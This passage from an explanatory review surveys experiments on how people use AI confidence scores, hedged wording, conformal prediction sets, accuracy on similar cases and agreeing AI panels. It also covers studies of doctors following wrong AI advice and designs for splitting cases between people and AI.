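To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted an equation in log odds, similar to the one that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists:

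log odds the person gives the AI of being right = b + w × log odds of the stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the figure. Someone who takes the figure at face value has b = 0 and w = 1, someone who ignores it has w = 0, and someone who has understood the reversed AI has a negative w. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as a 65% chance of being right and a stated 90% as about 89%.

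After each trial the model compares what happened with what the person expected. The error is 1 minus the person's estimate if the AI was right, and 0 minus the estimate if it was wrong. Then:

new b = b + learning rate × error

new w = w + learning rate × error × log odds of the stated confidence

The learning rates can differ for b and w, and for right and wrong answers. Suppose a person with the average starting values sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. The error is −0.89. With the typical rates for that group after a wrong answer (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person now treats a stated 90% as an 82% chance of being right, seven points lower than before the mistake.

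By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. In the reversed group, the people who learned ended with a w of −2.15. The others averaged 0.01, meaning that on average they had stopped using the confidence figure without discovering that it worked backwards. After the AI made a mistake, successful learners adjusted w about 30 times as fast as the rest. The equation matched 75% of individuals' choices, so it describes individuals only roughly.

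These participants found out the truth within moments every time, but ordinary work offers much less feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and an accountant who doesn't check figures that a tool presents confidently may never find out which were wrong. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

The AI's confidence was also far more informative than most real scores. Someone who knew the rule could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The experiment's settings imply an AUROC above 0.99, compared with about 0.69 for the retrained medical models described earlier. They also imply that even the standard AI was badly calibrated, since it was right about 96% of the time when it showed 60% confidence. Participants mainly had to find the confidence level that separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones, which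 is easier than learning that answers shown with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time.

Finally, participants had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI, because the dots contained no answer. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn what a tool's figure means. It didn't test whether they can combine that figure with their own estimate, as a radiologist must do after putting a patient's chance of cancer at 30%.

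### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence in a study of 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people also saw high or low confidence shown as a plain label, a label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording with icons for sources.

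People who saw a high-confidence sign rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and people who saw a low-confidence sign rated it at 3.62. This gap was as large as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. The signs affected ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, so a high-confidence sign made a dangerous dose look slightly more believable.

This result measures how strongly a confidence cue influences people, but not how useful the cue is. Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so participants could not have used the cues to find the errors. Participants also gave ratings and did not have to act on the advice.

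People trusted the chatbot most when it showed its confidence with a plain label and least when it used a percentage, but the differences were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, trust fell somewhat further, on average, among people who had seen high confidence.

Eight interviews by the same team suggest that percentages are hard to use partly because people interpret them differently. Some people took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings in one conversation. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to.

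A long answer can be reliable in some sentences and wrong in others, and a single confidence score doesn't show which. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed cues with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared chatbot responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty cues. The other groups saw one score for the whole response, a score for each step of the argument, or a red tint on each uncertain word.

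The tinted words made people agree with the chatbot more often (73% of the time, against 67% with no cue). The scores for each step instead made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches than the group with no cue, and left them less sure of their own answers. They seem to have relied on the scores rather than checking. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

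The experiment changed the source of the confidence scores as well as their level of detail. The tints came from token probabilities, and the other scores came from asking the model. As the Canberra example showed, a word can have a low probability because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, even when its confidence in the fact is high. Some words may therefore have been tinted because of phrasing rather than medical uncertainty.

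Whether percentages help can also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave university students ten hard questions and help from an AI that was right on six. On visual puzzles, students scored 25% alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI. Those who saw a probability for every option did best, but with 20 students in each group, the differences between kinds of AI help were not statistically significant.

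On logic questions from the US law school admission test, seeing the probabilities didn't help students. Those who saw them scored 47%, and those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. This is probably because the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so students couldn't use them to spot errors. Students who read an explanation written by the language model scored 72.5%.

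For the visual puzzles, the AI's probabilities contained information that students were not using. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers from the group that saw the probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule scored 69.5%, while the students scored 60.5%. The team devised this comparison after the experiment, so it needs a test on new people. It still suggests that people can see a useful confidence cue and gain much less from it than they could.

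### How readers take a chatbot's wording

Most people who use chatbots never see a confidence percentage, so they judge an answer by how it reads. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues reported that people who read language models' explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, so length acts as an uncalibrated confidence cue.

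Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations so that their tone matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates then came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This gain depends on the model's internal confidence being a useful guide to whether its answers are right.

The wording of a hedge seems to affect how people respond to it. In 2024 Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in most cases, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and gave more accurate answers themselves, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues note that impersonal hedges, such as "there is an uncertainty, but", were less effective.

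The review *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes hedges that lowered users' confidence and acceptance without making users more accurate. This is the expected result if a chatbot hedges right and wrong answers equally. Suppose it gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and hedging cuts the share that readers accept from 80% to 60% for both kinds. Readers avoid 6 mistakes but also reject 14 more right answers. Whether they are better off depends on what they do after rejecting those 20 additional answers.

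### Sets of candidate answers

A tool can also show uncertainty by offering several answers. Ithaca always lists 20 restorations, whatever its confidence, but a *conformal prediction set* is longer when uncertainty is higher. It also comes with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and tests it on people.

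Suppose a hospital has 99 past scans with known diagnoses and wants its sets to include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. For each old scan, it computes a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis

A high score means the model did badly. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. The set has one member if the model gives 90% to pneumonia and very little to anything else, and three if it gives 45%, 35% and 20% to three diagnoses.

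The guarantee follows from counting. If the new scan comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right diagnosis is in the set. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work, but a worse model produces longer sets.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90% of patients have common conditions, and the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of them but only 45% of patients with rare conditions, the overall figure is still 90%. The guarantee also fails if the new clinic's patients differ from the old ones.

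Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. One group worked alone. A second group always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets that included the right answer about as often as the top three did. The second and third groups knew how often their sets included the right answer.

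People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed lists on all three tasks (59% against 55% in the emotion task, for example). They also picked an answer from the set about as often as the stated guarantee would justify, so they seem to have understood the guarantee reasonably well.

The conformal sets were both shorter on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 answers) and more informative about uncertainty, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Much of the benefit came from cases where the set contained only one answer, which amounts to the tool giving a single confident answer. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so people were least able to help when the sets were long.

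People with conformal sets did better than the model alone on the photographs, but still did worse on the other two tasks. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67% of the time. No group saw a single answer with a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether a set is a better cue than a number.

A set also leaves out information that a percentage provides. With a cut-off of 15%, a scan the model scores at 80% for pneumonia and 20% for cancer gets the same set, containing both diagnoses, as a scan scored at 50% for each. A doctor would want to treat these patients differently. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way for a person to use such a set is not well defined, whereas decision theory specifies what to do with a calibrated probability.

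### The record on similar cases

Developers often advertise a tool's overall accuracy. That figure is the same for every case, so it can't help a user decide which outputs to doubt. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors should instead see how well a tool has done on past cases like the one in front of them, and supports this with an experiment on 272 people. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment in detail. The participants were members of the public who judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

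The researchers found similar cases by training a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be wrong. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases (80%) in the main task.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
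| The answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| The answer and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and both did slightly better than the AI itself. People who learned the AI's overall accuracy followed it more than people who saw only its answer, but their decisions were hardly any better.

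The gains over showing the AI's answer alone are modest, at about one extra correct answer in 40. Behzad and colleagues also recruited the group without an AI separately, and their accuracy tests compare every other group with that one. These tests are weaker evidence on whether adding a confidence score is better than showing the answer alone.

The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that both cues, its confidence score and its record on similar cases, were below 80% for four of them and above 80% for the other four. The low values were a useful warning, while the high ones were misleading. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw either cue were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answer when the cues were low and more likely to accept it when they were high. In the misleading cases, seeing the confidence score multiplied the odds of accepting the AI's answer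 by about 2.8, and seeing its record on similar cases multiplied them by about 1.9.

When an AI was wrong but confident, showing the record on similar cases did harm compared with showing nothing, according to the detailed results from Gurney and colleagues. The record may have done less harm than a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers present the record as especially valuable in this situation, but their results support only a weaker claim.

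Participants shown either cue also had about twice the odds of following the AI when it was right, so a hospital would have to weigh the two effects. If a tool's confident outputs are nearly always correct, users would benefit from the cue many times for each confident mistake. With a tool that gives high probabilities to wrong answers, as some language models do, the harm could outweigh the benefit.

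### The user's own confidence

A good decision depends on the user's confidence in their own answer as well as the AI's confidence. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and a doctor with separate evidence thinks there is a 70% chance that the patient doesn't. If both are calibrated for a group in which half the patients have the disease, the combined odds of disease are 4 to 1 multiplied by 3 to 7, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of 63%. If the doctor is instead 90% sure that the patient doesn't have the disease, the odds become 4 to 9, and the probability falls to 31%. The doctor should accept the AI's answer in the first case and reject it in the second, although the AI's confidence is the same in both.

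In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students were less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they were more confident in their own. The 27 master's students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. The analysis covers 206 puzzles on which the student and the AI disagreed. Students switched 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence, after allowing for whether the student and the AI were right.

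This was an exploratory analysis of a small group. It shows that the surest students resisted the AI, but not that they were wise to do so. The students got only 37% of the puzzles right on their own and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so resisting it made sense for the surest students only if they were right much more often than the rest. Cohen and colleagues point out that such resistance helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right.

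A person's confidence can also rise for bad reasons. In the same experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50% and left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing an explanation afterwards raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports two studies in which people planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan from ChatGPT. Those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second, with 300 people, the researchers chose at random who would see the plan. Seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

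The researchers had removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but often failed to notice that the step was missing. If reading an AI's answer makes people more confident, their confidence afterwards is a poor guide to whether they should overrule the AI, while a rating they give beforehand at least comes from their own knowledge.

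## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

Showing an AI's output as evidence protects users from its mistakes only if they notice some of them. The people who planned camping trips with ChatGPT often overlooked a missing step, but they weren't professional planners. Experts might do better in their own field, and several research teams have tested this by giving doctors faulty AI advice.

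### A heart-sound classifier that failed

In November 2026, npj Digital Medicine published a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

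The AI was wrong on every case in the last block, so a physician who accepted all its answers would have scored zero. The physicians still scored 58%, but most of them never reported the pattern of errors. Noticing the pattern matters because a doctor who realises that the tool has broken can stop using it and warn everyone else, which helps more patients than rejecting one bad answer.

The wrong advice may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which could have made the sounds harder to classify even without an AI. More than a third of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most tools do in practice, and a slow decline would presumably be harder to notice.

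### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the information they needed to discover an AI's mistake. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

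In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
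|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The ratings are nearly the same in both experiments, although the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in one and not at all in the other. The ratings varied with the labels and hardly at all with the patients' recovery.

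Acting on a wrong label can also produce evidence that seems to support it. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. A physician who counted recoveries without considering who had received the drug would conclude that the AI was right. Only about three "highly sensitive" patients would go untreated, too few to show much about how that group did without the drug.

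Vinas and colleagues concede that some deference may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, and the physicians did not know how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, so they might have assumed that someone had. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 17 "less sensitive" patients, and about 12 of them recovered. By a rough calculation, that result is about 26 times more probable if the drug cures 70% of such patients than if it cures 40%. A physician who began 90% sure that the rate was 40%, and considered 70% the only alternative, should have ended up only about 26% sure. Trusting the label was defensible at the start, but the outcomes of 60 patients gave good reason to stop. But physicians who see outcomes one at a time have to keep the tally in their heads, which is difficult.

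In the first experiment, neither the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how closely they followed the labels. Asking them whether they trusted the AI would therefore not have identified those most at risk of following wrong advice.

### What a 7% rate of automation bias means

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The percentage affects which genetic tests will work. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, so if a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test may miss a mutation.

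In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate this percentage for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task for the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers reported automation bias in about 7% of estimates, or 38 of all 560 that experts made with the AI. They counted an estimate as biased when the expert's unaided estimate had been on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's figure and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

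That total includes every case in which the AI was right, where this error could not occur, so the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice must be higher than 7%. Suppose the AI was wrong on a quarter of the estimates, and the experts had originally been right on 80% of those. The error would then have been possible in 112 cases, and 38 errors would be a rate of 34%.

The experts also moved from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 29 times. So when they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, they were wrong more often than right. Yet their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. The tool would therefore look successful to a hospital that considered only average error, but it might not to one that cared about which samples to sequence.

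Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any help. Nobody in the study made a second estimate without the AI, so there is no way to subtract this ordinary variation.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts abandoned a correct judgement equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280. When they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few cases and such variable errors, the difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less.

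Other medical studies have found similar rates. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which the rate ranged from 6% to 11%. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used a language model to classify deposits in neck arteries, and 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) changed from right to wrong. Their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. The new mistakes were mostly in borderline categories, where reports were ambiguous and doctors had less reason to reject the model's answer.

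### Answering before seeing the AI

One popular remedy for overreliance on AI is *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes users think before they accept an AI's answer. Usually, users record their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced overreliance but required more effort from users.

One group in the heart-sound study answered before seeing the AI's answer, and Neely reports that this did not improve their performance. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

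*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two arrangements in two other medical tasks. Fourteen radiologists looking for knee injuries on MRI scans were right 77% of the time when they answered first and 84% when they saw the AI's answer from the start. Among 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), the figures were 66% and 82%.

In the MRI study, the radiologists seem to have stuck with their first answers. They agreed with the AI on 68% of scans both before and after seeing its answer. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 76% to 77%, although the AI was right 80% of the time. Answering first may have protected them from overreliance, but it led them to use the AI's advice too little.

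The ECG result is harder to interpret because different people used each arrangement. Cabitza and colleagues measured unaided accuracy (54%) only in the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the other group may have been better at reading ECGs.

Stubbornness can't explain the heart-sound result either, because people who stick to their own answers should do better when the AI is always wrong. With only 48 physicians across both groups, some of the 13-point difference may be due to chance.

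These studies don't necessarily contradict the 2021 result, because a design can reduce both overreliance and accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users accept 75 of its right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones. If answering first makes them warier, they might accept only 10 wrong answers but also only 65 right ones. In a yes-or-no task, they would avoid 5 errors and make 10 new ones. Cognitive forcing is therefore most promising when the AI is often wrong and users' own first answers are good.

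### A second reader who never sees the AI

Cabitza and colleagues also examined a design they call *displacement*, which hides the AI's answer from the doctors so that they can't defer to it. One doctor reads the case alone. If the AI reaches the same answer, that answer stands. If not, a second doctor reads the case without seeing either opinion and makes the final decision.

If each doctor is right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct decision is:

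H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers cases in which the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second doctor sides with that one. In the MRI study, H was 76% and A was 80%, which gives about 87%.

The table compares this design with the alternatives in four medical tasks. The X-ray and endoscopy studies had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

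| Arrangement | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer from the start | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement scored highest in three of the four tasks, although its one-point lead on X-rays was not statistically significant. It did badly on ECGs because a second reader who is right only 54% of the time judges disagreements poorly. In endoscopy, the result was 85%, below the formula's prediction of about 89%, probably because people and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult.

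The displacement figures come from a simulation in which Cabitza and colleagues paired readers at random, using judgements already recorded. No clinic worked this way. In a real department, a doctor who receives a case for a second reading may guess that someone disagreed about it, unless the hospital mixes in routine cases.

The design also uses more of the doctors' time than showing one doctor the AI's answer. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 32 scans in 100, so the design would need 132 readings for every 100 scans. Some of the improvement may come from the extra doctor rather than from hiding the AI's answer, and the study has no comparison with two doctors who both see that answer. Hiding the answer also prevents a doctor from weighing it together with information the AI lacks.

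### Evidence without a verdict

Cognitive forcing delays the AI's verdict and displacement hides it, while evaluative AI gives no verdict and shows only the evidence for and against each answer. Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in 2023, and it did better than recommendations in the test described earlier. For example, someone judging whether a used car is overpriced might see that high mileage and worn seats support "overpriced", while a recent service and good equipment support "reasonable". The buyer then has to decide which points matter more.

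The proposal is based on a criticism of ordinary AI explanations, which justify a conclusion the system has already reached. A persuasive justification for a wrong answer can make the mistake harder to see. Without a recommendation, users have no wrong verdict to accept, but the AI still influences them because it selects which evidence to show. If it misses the rust in a photograph, the buyer may miss it too.

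*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use evidence when they are also given a verdict. In the study, 208 online workers each assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. All of them saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could click to open the two documents behind them. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

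Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right and whether its certainty was high or low. When they had an explanation from the AI, they used the documents less often, but went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

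People's preference for evidence was even clearer in a pilot for the study. Warren and colleagues asked volunteers to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and the volunteers often read the documents and ignored the AI. To make people pay attention to the AI, the researchers changed the question to whether they would use its verdict or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

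These usefulness ratings don't show whether the documents helped people catch more errors. Everyone in the main experiment could open the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. The documents were also one click away on the same page. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. Busy users will probably check evidence only if it is very easy to reach.

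### When several assessments agree

A tool can also show users the separate judgements behind its verdict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the overall assessment, while others also saw the two partial ones.

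The researchers expected people to take it as a warning when the assessment based on the photographs disagreed with the one based on the specifications. They chose the cars so that the overall answer was right 75% of the time whether or not these partial assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore not evidence that the overall answer was right.

Participants treated agreement among the partial assessments as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, participants who saw them accepted more right answers (80.0%, compared with 70.8% without them) but rejected fewer wrong ones (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants rejected about 46% of wrong answers without them and 47% with them.

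Displaying agreement still made decisions more accurate overall. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.75 × 9.2 points and the loss is 0.25 × 12.5 points, a net improvement of 3.8 points. But if people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the display would make decisions less accurate overall.

The two partial assessments also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistaken assumptions about car prices. A user who counts them as independent confirmation makes an error similar to that of the doctor who counts two flags based on the same X-ray feature as separate evidence.

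*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found a similar response to panels of separate AI advisers. In the first of two studies, 260 people predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They gave their own answers first, then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time.

Three AI advisers were better than one for income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (about 68% against 64%), but made no significant difference for reoffending. Five were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But they had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their errors overlapped.

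With three advisers, a single dissenting AI made a large difference to people who disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agree | One dissents | Switched to a right majority: all three agree | One dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Dissent helped people keep their right answers but made them less willing to correct their wrong ones. When five AIs split three to two, people lost confidence, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

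Panels that agreed in this experiment were right more often. In the used-car experiment, agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right, but people still followed it. Users apparently can't tell from the screen whether agreement is a useful sign, so a tool that displays agreement should also show how often agreed answers have been correct. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it implies about reliability.

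### What accept-or-reject tasks leave out

Many of these experiments allowed only two responses and gave participants little other information. A doctor who doubts an AI's answer can order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians have a patient's history and usually more than two options. Even the fact-checkers who chose "do more research" didn't go on to do any. Critics can reasonably object that such tasks measure willingness to follow an AI's advice rather than expert judgement.

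Two-option tasks also make reliance hard to measure. Mishra and colleagues used the share of correct decisions as their main measure of "appropriate reliance". It rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the overall answer to 66.9% among those who also saw the partial assessments and explanations. But the second group was simply more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. Someone who accepted every answer without looking at a car would have scored 75%, better than either group. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, as this team did.

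Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its figure. Suppose a pathologist correctly puts a sample at 30% tumour cells, the AI wrongly says 10%, and the pathologist settles on 20%. The weight is 0.5. The new estimate is below the 25% needed for sequencing, so the AI's error led to the wrong decision even though the pathologist compromised rather than accepting its figure. An accept-or-reject task would miss this influence.

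Rosbach and colleagues found that in the experts' final estimates, their own first figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44. The AI's true influence may be smaller, because an expert who looks carefully at an image a second time may move closer to the truth, and so closer to a fairly accurate AI, even without reading its figure. But the experts also moved towards the AI when this made their estimates worse, which is harder to explain by a second look.

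For some comparisons, the team used a version of the measure that ignores direction. If an expert starts at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and moves away to 20%, the score is 0.33, the same as if the expert had moved a third of the way towards the AI's estimate.

The pathologists could choose any percentage, so the objection to accept-or-reject tasks does not undermine the finding that an AI's figure influences expert estimates. Nor does it undermine much of the result from Vinas and colleagues. Their physicians made yes-or-no treatment decisions, but they also gave mistaken ratings on a 100-point scale, so the labels had affected their beliefs as well as their choices. The other half of the objection still applies to that result, since a real patient's history might have given the physicians a reason to doubt the labels.

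The researchers measured the effect of visible agreement by comparing people who did the same task with different displays, so the task's simplicity alone can't explain the effect. The effect might still be weaker among car dealers, whom the researchers excluded, or among people who could inspect the car.

The error rates in these experiments don't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong, or which images it would be given, and removed most of the ways a professional would check. Neely suggests that organisations measure their own rate by planting known errors among the cases their reviewers handle and counting how many the reviewers catch. A manager also needs the share caught to apply the rule for deciding when to check an output.

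## Studies that compare advising people with dividing the cases

In most of the experiments described so far, a person made the final decision on every case. A hospital or a fact-checking service could instead let the AI decide everything, not use the AI at all, or let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's output as evidence is worth their time only if doing so works better than all three alternatives.

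Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. They also fell short, on average, on tasks that involved making a decision, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

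Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the conditions that favoured combinations are probably rarer now. But the weaker party can still improve the result in individual cases, even if the average for the whole task doesn't show it, so a designer needs to know which cases people improve. The historians who tested Ithaca were far less accurate than the tool when they worked alone, but with its help they were more accurate than the tool was by itself.

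### Comparing a person with the AI at each level of confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) considers an AI that gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. Someone who always follows the AI will call the statement true when x is above 50% and false when it is below, so they will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 81% they are right 81% of the time, and at x = 24% they are right 76% of the time.

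Now let V(x) be the probability that a real person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. The rule for dividing the cases is:

give the case to a person if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise let the AI decide

For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, V(x) could never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because a person with nothing to add could copy the AI's answer. If V(x) is lower, people are making that answer worse.

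An organisation can estimate V(x) from past decisions that people made while seeing the AI's probability. It can then predict how accurate other designs would be without trying each one. This works if a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on its wording or on how the designer chose which cases to send them.

That assumption can fail when the person and the AI have the same information. If neither has any information about a statement, the AI shows 50% and the person can only guess. If the AI is certain about every statement in a batch, but its display shows only 50% for each because half of them are true, a person with the same information would get them all right. The display is identical both times, but the person's accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

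### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, without internet access. The researchers calibrated the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false". Participants from the US public could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct classification. After each answer, they learned whether the statement was true.

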